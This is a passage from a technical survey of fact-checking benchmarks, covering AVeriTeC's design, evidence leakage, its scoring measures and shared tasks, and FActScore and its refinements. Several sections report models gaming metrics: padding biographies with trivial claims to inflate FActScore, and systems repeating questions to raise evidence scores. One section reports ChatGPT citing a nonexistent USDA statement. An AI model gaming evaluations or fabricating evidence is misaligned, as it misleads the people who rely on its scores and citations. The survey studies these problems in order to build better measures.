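The sample is small, and both websites are American. The researchers also recorded only one method per claim, so a program might have refuted some of these claims by another method. Their argument is strongest against programs that search with the words of the claim. A program that first looked for the origin of a rumour, as journalists do, could avoid the problem.

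### Three faults in earlier datasets

Researchers had already built datasets from real claims, but these had three common faults.

**Context dependence.** Some claims, such as "unemployment is rising", make sense only alongside the article they came from.

The evidence attached to a claim may not justify its label. One dataset reuses the documents that Snopes cited in its fact checks. Its annotators judged that 45.5% of the passages neither supported nor opposed the claim, and that most of the others supported it, although most of the claims were false. A journalist may cite a document to show where a rumour started, which helps a reader of the whole article but misleads a program that is given only the passage.

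MultiFC, a 2019 dataset with claims from 26 fact-checking organisations, pairs each claim with Google search results, which can include evidence published after the claim. Glockner and colleagues found that for 69.7% of its 16,244 false claims, the results included a fact-checking article or text that discussed the claim's truth. For instance, the results for a story about the singer Merle Haggard's will include a description of it as fake news.

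These leaks affected what models learned. A BERT classifier trained on MultiFC's PolitiFact claims chose the right label for 59.3% of test claims with leaked evidence and 25.9% of those without. It did almost as well overall when it saw the search results without the claim (51.3% against 51.9%), so the evidence in MultiFC gives away the label, much as the wording of a claim does in FEVER.

Removing the leaks doesn't fix the dataset. The researchers examined 100 false claims for which their automatic search had found no leaks. They found leaks for 32, and only 15 had any refuting evidence that wasn't leaked.

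In *AVERITEC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) set out to fix all three faults. Their dataset, usually written AVeriTeC, contains 4,568 English claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. They compare it with earlier datasets, including LIAR-PLUS, which adds explanations from fact-checking articles to the PolitiFact statements in Wang's LIAR, and CHEF, a Chinese dataset.

| Dataset | Claim is clear by itself | Evidence is sufficient | Evidence has no leaks |
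|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-PLUS | No | Yes | No |
| MultiFC | No | No | No |
| Snopes dataset | No | No | Yes |
| Climate-FEVER | No | No | Yes |
| CHEF | No | Yes | No |
| AVeriTeC | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How AVeriTeC was built

The team started with 8,000 fact-checking articles and discarded 1,339 that were duplicates, behind paywalls or no longer online. Paid annotators then worked on each claim in up to five steps, with a different person doing each step.

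1. An annotator reads the article, extracts its central claim and decontextualises it, a step the team calls normalisation. The annotator also records who made the claim, when, and which place it concerns.
2. Another annotator turns the journalist's investigation into questions, answers them from web pages and chooses a verdict.
3. A third annotator, who hasn't seen the article, chooses a verdict from the questions and answers alone and writes a justification.
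4. If the two verdicts differ, a new annotator revises the questions and answers.
5. Another new annotator repeats the blind check. If the verdicts still differ, the team drops the claim.

Normalisation deals with context dependence, and the blind check deals with insufficient evidence. About a quarter of the claims in the final dataset needed the second round. The check is useful but not conclusive. Because most of the claims are false, two people could both answer "refuted" even when the evidence was insufficient.

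To measure agreement, new annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, starting from the questions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.503, compared with 0.684 for FEVER. The paper's preferred measure is a version of kappa that treats all four labels as equally likely by chance. It gives 0.619, which implies that annotators chose the same label about 71% of the time. Lower agreement than in FEVER is not surprising, because these annotators could gather different evidence from the web, while FEVER's all worked from the same Wikipedia.

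AVeriTeC doesn't guarantee a source. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that knowing the claimant's name makes it possible to recover the reasoning behind a claim by asking the right questions. A system therefore has to investigate the claim, as it would outside a benchmark.

### Keeping out hindsight

Annotators could not use the fact-checking article itself as evidence, and their search tool was set to return only pages from before the claim. The team describes this protection as approximate, because Google sometimes misjudges a page's date, and annotators who could not date a claim used the date of the fact check, which may be several days later. About 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking websites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

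The protection was weaker than this suggests. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, recovered publication dates for the web pages behind the answers. Of the 2,232 answers they could date reliably, 419 (18.8%) came from pages published after the claim. A language model's accuracy on supported and refuted claims was 78.2% with only evidence dated before the claim and 84.4% with all the evidence. They attribute about half of this gain to hindsight. The rest arises because the date filter also removes undated pages and leaves many claims with little or no evidence.

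Hindsight matters because the right verdict on a claim can change. In April 2020 Facebook was removing posts that called COVID-19 man-made, and in May 2021 it allowed them again because scientists and officials had begun to take the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously. A program that reads later articles may give a claim from 2020 today's verdict, which a fact checker at the time could not have reached.

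The model may also have learned the outcome in training. AVeriTeC orders its claims by date so that researchers can test a model on claims newer than its training data, but the original test claims end in December 2021, too early to help with current models. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) still uses the 500 development claims as its main benchmark, because AVeriTeC has fewer problems with leaked and insufficient evidence than earlier datasets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) uses AVeriTeC's labels but argues that its evidence is too clean and complete to test how a system handles poor sources.

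### The fourth label

AVeriTeC's labels are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". FEVER has no equivalent of the last label, which covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context.

In one example, the American politician Morgan Griffith said in November 2020 that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Total emissions had fallen from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017. But carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The annotators chose the fourth label because the claim is right about the longer period but omits the increase.

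FEVEROUS had left out cherry-picking, so including it is a step towards real fact checking. However, the label combines cherry-picking with conflicting evidence, which is a different problem. Detecting a conflict requires comparing sources, while detecting cherry-picking requires a standard for what a fair account would have included, and the evidence may contain no contradiction at all. Only 6.3% of the original test claims have this label, so a system can ignore it with little effect on its overall score.

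### The AVeriTeC score

Like the FEVER score, the AVeriTeC score gives credit for a verdict only if the system also found the right evidence. It measures how similar the system's evidence is to the reference evidence, because exact matching doesn't suit evidence from the open web.

Let Y be the annotators' question-answer pairs for a claim and Ŷ the system's pairs, of which only the first ten count. A function f(ŷ, y) measures how similar a system's pair is to an annotator's pair. AVeriTeC uses METEOR, a measure from machine translation that counts matching words and allows for different forms and synonyms. The evidence score is

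u(Ŷ, Y) = (1 / |Y|) × max Σ f(ŷ, y) X(ŷ, y),

where the sum covers all combinations of pairs, and X(ŷ, y) is 1 if the scorer matches ŷ with y and 0 otherwise. Each pair can have only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the matching with the highest total, which gives the measure its name, Hungarian METEOR.

Suppose a system returns two pairs for a claim with two annotated pairs, A and B, and the similarities are as follows:

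| | Annotated pair A | Annotated pair B |
|---|---|---|
| System's pair 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| System's pair 2 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Matching 1 with A and 2 with B gives (0.40 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.225. Matching 2 with A and 1 with B gives (0.35 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.325. The evidence score is the higher value, 0.325. This is above the recommended cutoff of 0.25, so the system earns a point if its verdict is also right. The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims that earn a point.

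FEVER's evidence rule is a special case of AVeriTeC's. If f is 1 for identical evidence and 0 for anything else, u is the share of the annotated evidence that the system found. With a cutoff of 1, the system must find a complete evidence set. If a claim has several sets, the scorer can use the best result among them. AVeriTeC is stricter in that it also requires matching evidence for claims labelled "not enough evidence". A program that returns no evidence and always gives this label therefore scores zero on AVeriTeC but not on FEVER.

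### When two people disagree on the evidence

Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied the measure to the 100 claims that people had annotated twice. The average evidence score was 0.22, below the cutoff of 0.25. One annotator's work, scored as a system's submission, would have failed on many claims, including some where the verdict was right.

The low scores often came from different wording or from different questions that led to the same conclusion. To check a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator might ask where the country ranks in Africa (ninth of 53) and another how much an average person drinks (7.1 litres). Both questions can be useful, but their answers share almost no words.

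A system can therefore lose points for good evidence, and even the most careful work may score well below 100%. The measure is also poor at separating good evidence from bad. The team's baseline system had an average evidence score of 0.21, almost the same as the people's, but its low scores were much more often due to wrong evidence. Results also depend on the cutoff. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.2 raises the baseline's AVeriTeC score from 15% to 23%.

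### The baseline with and without the right evidence

The baseline searches Google with the main words of the claim and with questions that a language model generates. It selects three sentences from the results and generates a question for each. A BERT model then classifies each question-answer pair as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant. If some pairs support the claim and others refute it, the system labels the claim "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

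| System | Evidence score | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|
| Version without search | 0.11 | 2% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), without search | 0.16 | 10% |
| Baseline | 0.21 | 15% |
| Version given the annotators' evidence | 1.00 | 49% |

Supplying the annotators' evidence more than triples the score, to 49%, so finding evidence is a large part of the difficulty. But 49% is still below the 62% that always answering "refuted" would score with the same evidence. One cause is the rule for mixed evidence. Many questions only add background to a true claim, and when the BERT model mistakes one for a refutation, the rule gives the whole claim the fourth label. Even with the annotators' evidence, only about 10% of the baseline's answers with that label were right.

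The search often failed because the baseline system generated the wrong questions. In a sample of 20 claims, Google returned useful evidence for 9 with the baseline's questions and for 16 with the annotators' questions. The annotators had read the journalist's article and knew which approach had worked.

ChatGPT correctly judged a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens to be true, but supported this with a US Department of Agriculture statement that doesn't exist. The AVeriTeC score doesn't check whether an answer matches its cited page, so invented evidence can pass if its wording is close enough to the reference evidence.

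### The 2024 competition

Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, report on a competition with 21 entries. They added 1,215 newer claims to the test set and supplied a "knowledge store" of about 955 web documents per claim, so that teams did not have to pay for searches. The winning team, TUDA_MAI, scored 63%, compared with 11% for an updated baseline. The team used GPT-4o to break each claim into questions, answer them from the knowledge store and choose a verdict.

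The winner's average evidence score was 0.34, compared with 0.22 between two people. This doesn't show that the system investigated better than people do. The knowledge store included the annotators' own sources, and the system submitted about nine pieces of evidence per claim, while annotators wrote fewer than three questions on average. The score doesn't penalise extra evidence. Some teams found that even repeating a question helped slightly, because the copy could be matched with a second annotated pair. In the example above, submitting pair 1 twice would raise the evidence score from 0.325 to 0.35. When the organisers added two copies of each question to the baseline's output, its AVeriTeC score rose by half a point.

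A more serious problem emerged when participants rated 278 samples of evidence by hand. The automatic evidence score barely correlated with their ratings, at 0.005 for coverage of the annotators' evidence and 0.008 for relevance, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In one case, the system's evidence contradicted the annotators' by giving different numbers, but scored highly because the wording was similar. Both methods ranked the teams in much the same order, so the competition probably identified the stronger systems. But the score is a poor guide to whether the evidence for a particular claim was good.

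Because of an error with dates, the knowledge store for some of the new claims also contained later web pages, including fact checks of those claims. The effect seems to have been small. TUDA_MAI scored 61% on the older claims, which the error didn't affect, and 64% on the new ones.

The rare labels remained difficult. TUDA_MAI scored 73% on refuted claims but 12% on those with not enough evidence and 19% on those with conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Papelo, a team name that also appeared in FEVER's 2018 competition, stopped its system from using either rare label because the language model chose them too often, and still came fifth.

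Some later papers report only label accuracy, which is easier to raise. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reached 76.4% on the development set with a model of only 4 billion parameters and live web search. It lists TUDA_MAI's system at 72.4% on the same measure. Always answering "refuted" would get 61%. GPT-4o reached only 53.2% without evidence, although it had correctly labelled almost nine in ten of FEVER's supported and refuted claims from memory. AVeriTeC's extra labels explain part of this difference, but its claims also seem much harder to judge from memory.

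### A new evidence measure

As a replacement, Akhtar and colleagues proposed Ev2R, which compares facts rather than words. A language model splits the system's evidence and the annotators' evidence into atomic facts, then checks each fact against the other set of evidence. Precision is the share of the system's facts that the annotators' evidence supports, and recall is the share of the annotators' facts that the system's evidence supports.

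These figures still penalise a different line of inquiry. "7.1 litres per person" doesn't support "ninth of 53 countries", however useful both may be. Ev2R therefore has a second part, in which a trained classifier reads the claim with the system's evidence and estimates the probability p of the correct verdict. The final score is the average of p and the F1 score from the first part:

Ev2R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × p,

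If unfamiliar evidence points clearly to the right verdict, p is high and makes up for some of the loss.

The researchers compared these scores on AVeriTeC with people's judgements of whether a system's evidence led to the same verdict as the annotators' evidence. The correlation was 0.50 for the full Ev2R score with GPT-4o, 0.31 for recall alone and −0.03 for Hungarian METEOR. Ev2R is a clear improvement, but with a correlation of 0.50 it can still often be wrong about single claims.

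### The 2025 competition

The winning system of 2024 depended on a commercial model that many fact-checking organisations might not be able to afford and that its owner could change at any time. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes stricter rules for the next round. Systems had to use models with downloadable weights, run on one graphics processor with 23 GB of memory, and average no more than a minute per claim. The organisers ran the seven systems themselves on 1,000 claims from 2024.

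CTU AIC won with 33.17%, and the baseline scored 20.23%. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 63%, because the claims, the permitted models and the evidence measure had all changed. Evidence now had to exceed a recall of 0.5 under Ev2R. When the organisers ran the winning system with GPT-4o, its score dropped to 26.90%. Nobody had tuned the system for GPT-4o, but the result makes it unlikely that smaller models alone explain the gap between the two years.

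The competition used only Ev2R's recall, without the classifier. This avoids penalising background information, but it also drops the part of Ev2R meant to credit alternative evidence. The automatic score's correlation with human ratings of coverage still rose from almost zero the year before to about 0.41.

The new measure also seems to have revealed that systems handle numbers poorly. CTU AIC scored 17% on numerical claims and 40% on claims about events or properties. In 2024 TUDA_MAI had scored 58% and 64% on the same two types. The organisers think the change of measure contributed to the wider gap, which makes sense if Hungarian METEOR had been giving credit for sentences with the right words but the wrong figures.

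### Images and text in 2026

AVeriTeC's annotators had excluded claims that depend on images, although many online rumours consist of a real photograph with a false caption. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to check such claims. Its dataset was built in much the same way as AVeriTeC and has 1,297 claims, 352 of them in the test set. Journalists had used reverse image search, which finds other pages containing the same picture, for about two-thirds of the test claims.

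HUMANE came first among the six teams that reached the final phase, with a score of 0.5455. ADA-AGGR scored 0.5369 and the baseline 0.1136. According to the *Proceedings of the Ninth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop (FEVER)* (2026), HUMANE's system uses several model agents to analyse the text and images, writes questions and answers from their reports, and then gives a verdict.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
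|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Text | Text | Text with images |
| Test claims | About 2,200 | 1,000 | 352 |
| Evidence measure | Hungarian METEOR | Ev2R recall | Ev2R recall, extended to images |
| Cutoff | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Models | Any | Open weights, limited hardware | Any |
| Winner | 63% | 33.17% | 54.55% |
| Baseline | 11% | 20.23% | 11.36% |

Images made the evidence harder to score. Two people's ratings of coverage correlated at 0.50, but the automatic score correlated with people's ratings at only 0.31, and at 0.06 for HUMANE's evidence. HUMANE, the winner, submitted only text. The automatic scorer counted a missing image as missing evidence, while human raters often considered the text sufficient, so HUMANE's evidence may have been better than its score.

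Here too, a system may score well by remembering claims from its training data. Only 22 of the test claims date from after the training cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind HUMANE's system. HUMANE scored higher on these (0.73) than on the older claims (0.53). We would expect the opposite if its score came mostly from memory, but 22 claims are too few to tell.

### People still choose the claim

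In all three competitions, as in FEVER, systems received claims that people had already selected and rewritten. The annotators who did the rewriting had the journalist's article, which explained what the claim meant and what was wrong with it. A program that started from the original speech or social media post would not have that explanation.

Selection also affects the mix of true and false claims. AVeriTeC includes every claim from its period that the fact-checking database listed as true, but these make up only about a quarter of the dataset because journalists tend to investigate statements they doubt. Most factual sentences in an ordinary article are probably true, and many are too trivial to check. A program that has learned a bias toward judging claims false could wrongly flag many true sentences in such an article, and this problem would not show up in its AVeriTeC score.

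## FActScore: scoring a long answer fact by fact

An AVeriTeC system returns one verdict on one claim. A biography written by a language model may contain thirty or forty claims, some right and some wrong, so a single label doesn't describe it well. If one unsupported statement fails the whole text, a biography with one wrong date gets the same label as one that is entirely invented. A label such as "partly supported" covers almost everything between fully right and fully wrong, and annotators tend to disagree about when to use it.

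In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) replaced the label with a percentage. They split a text into atomic claims, which they call atomic facts, and calculated the percentage that a chosen source supports. Sentences would have been too large a unit because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

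### The formula for factual precision

Let A be the list of atomic claims in a text y, and C the source used to check them. The text's factual precision is

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ I[C supports a],

where |A| is the number of claims, the sum runs over every claim a in A, and I is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it answers. Refusals don't count.

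Suppose a model writes this biography of the invented architect of the Tarnwick Bridge:

> Edith Marlow was an English architect. She designed the Tarnwick Bridge, which opened in 1931, and the town library. She died in 1958.

| Atomic claim | What the source contains | I |
|---|---|---|
| Edith Marlow was English. | The same | 1 |
| Edith Marlow was an architect. | The same | 1 |
| Edith Marlow designed the Tarnwick Bridge. | The same | 1 |
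| The Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1931. | It opened in 1932 | 0 |
| Edith Marlow designed the library in Tarnwick. | Nothing | 0 |
| Edith Marlow died in 1958. | The same | 1 |

The factual precision is 4/6, or 66.7%. The claim about the library and the wrong year both score zero because the formula doesn't distinguish claims the source doesn't cover (NOTENOUGHINFO in FEVER) from claims it contradicts (REFUTED).

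The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come fairly close to meeting the first and third assumptions. They advise against using the measure on debatable subjects or on human writing that deceives by implication.

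### What people found in 2023

The team sampled 183 people who had Wikipedia pages and gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by each name. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, first split each biography into individual claims, and annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators, who had fact-checking experience, then compared each claim with Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography. When two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

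| System | Prompts answered | Atomic claims per answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI, with web search | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

PerplexityAI's score is surprisingly low, since it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. This is partly because of a third label, "irrelevant", for claims that had nothing to do with the person or that elaborated on an unsupported claim. The published percentages add up only if irrelevant claims count as unsupported. Irrelevant claims made up 14.8% of PerplexityAI's total, more than the 11.1% that Wikipedia didn't support, partly because the system copied search results about other subjects. Without them, its score would have been about 85%. Its citations didn't indicate accuracy either, since they appeared in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6%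 of its unsupported ones.

All three systems did worse on less famous people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the most obscure. Gaps in Wikipedia explain only a little of this. When the team searched the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people, they found support for three. Precision also fell towards the end of each biography, where the details were less familiar than nationality and profession, and earlier mistakes could lead to new ones.

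### How well the automatic version matched people

Min and colleagues built an automatic estimator to avoid the cost of human checking. InstructGPT splits the text into claims, a search program retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a second language model, the verifier, uses those passages to decide whether each claim is true. One variant also tests how probable the claim's words are, given text from Wikipedia, and accepts a claim only if it passes both checks.

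| Who or what checks the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| LLaMA (7 billion parameters) with both checks | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

The paper reports an error of less than 2%, but only with the best variant for each system. The LLaMA variant's scores are within two points of the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but ten points too low for PerplexityAI, while the ChatGPT variant is close only for PerplexityAI. Someone testing a new model has no human scores to show which variant is more accurate, so Min and colleagues recommend running both. Both variants still rank the three systems correctly.

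An accurate total can also hide many wrong verdicts. A verifier that wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others still reports the correct percentage of supported claims. When ChatGPT and LLaMA checked biographies written by ChatGPT, ChatGPT was better at identifying unsupported claims, with an F1 score of 80.2% against LLaMA's 70.5%, but LLaMA's total was much closer to the human one. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were unsupported claims that it accepted, so they only partly cancelled out. The total matters more for ranking models, while the individual verdicts matter more for telling a reader which sentence to distrust.

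In a sample of 30 wrong verdicts by ChatGPT, 70% occurred because the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. For instance, to reject a claim that an actor appeared in a certain film, a verifier may have to read the whole page and notice that it doesn't mention the film.

The team used the estimator to score 6,500 biographies from 12 models and from human writers. Scoring them by hand would have cost $26,000. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 wrote 61 claims per biography to ChatGPT's 37. Precision for open models with 7 billion parameters ranged from 17% to about 40%, and the human biographies scored highest. These results describe the models of early 2023, but later measures of long answers mostly keep the method's two steps of splitting the text into claims and checking each one.

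### What can go wrong in the splitting

FEVER's annotators wrote short claims that could stand alone. In FActScore, a program has to extract such claims from running text, so a low score may result from bad splitting rather than factual errors in the text. In the human study, annotators divided InstructGPT's claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's splits with human ones and found a different number of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, usually because ChatGPT had produced more.

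Some invented sentences about the same bridge show the kinds of damage a splitter can do:

| Sentence | Atomic claim | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge can carry lorries if they cross one at a time. | The bridge can carry lorries. | The condition has gone, so a correct sentence becomes a wrong claim. |
| Marlow hired her sister after she left Leeds. | She left Leeds. | "She" could be either woman. |
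| Marlow resigned because the council cut her budget. | Marlow resigned. The council cut her budget. | Nobody will check whether the cut was the reason. |
| Marlow was an English architect. | Marlow was a person. | The claim is trivial and raises the score. |

Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that a splitter can also accidentally change a wrong detail into a correct one, in which case the checker gives the writer credit for a statement the writer never made.

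How the splitter divides a text affects the score, even when the split is faithful. If the splitter had left "Edith Marlow was an English architect" whole, the biography above would have scored 3/5, or 60%. If it had added "Edith Marlow was a person" and "The Tarnwick Bridge is a bridge", the score would have been 6/8, or 75%.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured this effect on 6,000 of the biographies that Min and colleagues collected. They kept the texts and the verifier the same and changed only the splitting method.

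| Splitting method | Atomic claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an entailment dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| PredPatt, based on grammar | 33.2 | 24.1% |

Average scores vary by 11 points across the methods for splitting sentences into claims, but most of that variation comes from PredPatt, which turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil" and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Among the methods that prompt a language model to split the sentences, average scores differ by little more than two points, even though one method produces twice as many claims as another. The choice of prompt is therefore unlikely to change the ranking of models whose scores are far apart, but it can change the ranking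 when scores are close. InstructGPT scored slightly higher than Alpaca 65B, an open model, with the WiCE prompt (43.2% against 42.8%), but almost four points lower with Wanner and colleagues' prompt.

Wanner and colleagues' prompt follows Bertrand Russell's idea that complex statements consist of simple facts, each about a property of one thing or a relation between two. The prompt doesn't give higher scores, but they prefer it because it splits sentences more completely. They compared methods by DecompScore, the average number of atomic claims per biography that the original sentences support. Their method averaged 42.3, FActScore's about 32 and WiCE's 20.0. Huang objects that a splitter could raise this number by restating the same claims in different words.

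The same check can serve as a filter: before consulting Wikipedia, the program removes every atomic claim that isn't supported by the sentence it came from. With FActScore's prompt, this raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%. Some of the gain probably didn't come from better splitting. The data included refusals such as "I don't have any information", and removing the odd claims extracted from these would also raise the average. The filter needs an extra model call for each claim, which in these experiments took 250 hours on a graphics processor, on top of 570 for splitting and checking.

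The score depends on how the claims are verified as well as on how the answer is split. *MedScore* (2025), which adapts the method to medical answers, found that changing the verification method greatly changed the result.

### When splitting helps a verdict and when it harms one

Many fact checkers split a text for a different purpose, to reach one verdict on the whole. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested in *Decomposition Dilemmas* whether this works better than checking the text in one piece. Their program searched for evidence on each atomic claim, scored each claim from 0 to 1, and labeled the text supported if the harmonic mean of the scores was above 0.5. Low scores pull this kind of average down sharply. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing yields 50%.

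| Text | Verifier | No splitting | VeriScore's splitter | FActScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| Answers from ChatGPT | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| Answers from ChatGPT | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

VeriScore's splitter extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable, about five per ChatGPT answer, while FActScore's extracts almost nine. FActScore's splitter helped the weak verifier AlignScore a little and harmed both stronger verifiers, and Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting mostly benefits weak verifiers. The number of claims seems to matter too, since GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the three, gained two points with VeriScore's splitter and lost seven with FActScore's.

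Simple claims are easier to check, but each extra claim gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a verifier correctly accepts 95% of true atomic claims, its mistakes are independent, and a text passes only if all its claims do. A true text with nine claims then passes 0.95⁹ ≈ 63% of the time. Hu and colleagues' harmonic mean is more forgiving than this rule, but each extra claim still adds a chance of error.

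*MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced one of these verifiers, did apply the strict rule. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised models, while taking two to four times as much time and money. The paper recommends against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

Splitting clearly helps in some cases. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims about numbers, found that it helped most when parts of a claim needed different verdicts, because separate questions retrieved better evidence for each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improved verdicts only when each part came with evidence chosen for it. Repeating the same evidence for every part didn't help and sometimes made verdicts worse. Separate searches may not be enough, though. Hu and colleagues ran one for every claim,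 and their stronger verifiers still often did worse.

Hu and colleagues also examined texts that the verifier judged correctly when whole but incorrectly after splitting. FActScore's splitter tended to cut too finely, which produced repetition and vague claims, while VeriScore's tended to leave things out. FActScore's splitter extracted "One factor is its performance in combat situations" from a passage on the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, without including what the factor affects. VeriScore's splitter dropped the sentence about the aircraft's prospects.

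They then asked GPT-4o to look for such errors and revise the split. On ChatGPT's answers, this raised accuracy with FActScore's splitter from 57.9% to 67.0%, just above the 65.3% without splitting. On political claims from PolitiFact, the gain was half a point. Two more rounds of work by a large model therefore gave, at best, a small advantage over not splitting.

The results undermine the idea that smaller claims always make checking more reliable. Splitting an answer into facts is still useful, because FActScore can't calculate a percentage without separate facts to count, and a single verdict doesn't show a reader where the error is.

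### Raising the score with trivial claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that a model can easily exploit the formula by repeating obvious facts. A biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times has a factual precision of 100%. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami in different words, it wrote that he is a professional player, part of a squad and a player in a league. Models trained to write like this can score over 80% while giving the reader almost no information.

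Ordinary models don't write this way unprompted. But developers have begun to train models to raise their FActScore, and such training could reward padding. Penalising short texts doesn't prevent this, since repetition makes a text longer.

CORE is a filter that runs between splitting and checking. It uses an entailment model to find claims that follow from one another and keeps only one of them, so ten versions of "Biden is a human" count once. It also weights each claim by how surprising it is. The user lists statements that hold for almost anyone in the domain, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous", and the weight of a claim c is approximately

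w(c) = −log P(c | h),

where h is the listed statement that makes c most probable. A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 3.0. The filter then selects the compatible set of claims with the highest total weight.

Jiang and colleagues report little extra computing time, although the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of claims. Someone also has to decide what counts as trivial in each domain, or let a model decide. A surprising claim can also be unimportant, such as an architect's shoe size, which is hard to guess but doesn't interest most readers.

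### True claims about two different people

*FActScore* checks each claim separately, which assumes that a text is true if all its claims are. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found a common case where this assumption fails. Asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, Llama 2 wrote about a man born in 1936 who died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the year of death is that of an American football coach with the same name. The biography describes a man who never existed, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim about one man or the other.

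Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave each model five retrieved passages, often about more than one of these people, and asked for a biography. To compute D-FActScore, their corrected measure, an annotator groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then matches each group to one Wikipedia page. Only that page can support the claims in the group. Human annotators applied both FActScore and D-FActScore to 100 biographies from each of three models.

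| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion parameters | 94.8% | 78.4% |

The ordinary scores are far higher than in Min and colleagues' study because the models had Wikipedia passages to copy from. Llama 2 copied more closely than Tulu 2, so its FActScore was higher, but it also mixed people up more often, so its D-FActScore was lower. The names were chosen to make models confuse people, so the gaps don't show how often this happens in everyday use.

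An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators but scored each of them too high, Llama 2 by eight points. It also relies on Wikipedia having a separate page for each person. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which Dick Hanley each page is about.

The usual kind of decontextualisation, replacing "he" with a name, fails here because both men have the same name. The claim would have to read "Dick Hanley, the swimmer born in 1936, died in 1970", which is no longer atomic. A verifier might reject it because of the year of birth, the sport or the year of death, or accept it after finding evidence for only one of them.

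A checker can get around this by giving the verifier both the atomic claim to judge ("Dick Hanley died in 1970") and the longer version as context. The verifier can then identify the man and the detail in question. However, it has more text to process for each claim, and a mistake in the context can cause a wrong verdict on a claim that was clear enough alone. For example, if the biography had given the swimmer's year of birth wrongly, the verifier might fail to identify him and reject correct claims about his career.

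### Testing and training the splitter

Huang's *DecMetrics* scores the split itself, before any fact checking, with three measures based on entailment:

- Completeness is the probability that the atomic claims, taken together, support the original text. It falls when the splitter leaves something out.
- Correctness is the share of atomic claims that the original text supports. It falls when the splitter adds or changes something.
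- Semantic entropy measures variety. The program puts claims that follow from one another in the same group and calculates −Σ P(G) log P(G), where P(G) is the share of claims in group G.

For the biography of Marlow, six separate claims give an entropy of log 6 ≈ 1.79. If the six claims had been three pairs of duplicates, the entropy would be log 3 ≈ 1.10. A splitter that returned the text unchanged would have perfect completeness and correctness but zero entropy, which is why Huang wants high values on all three.

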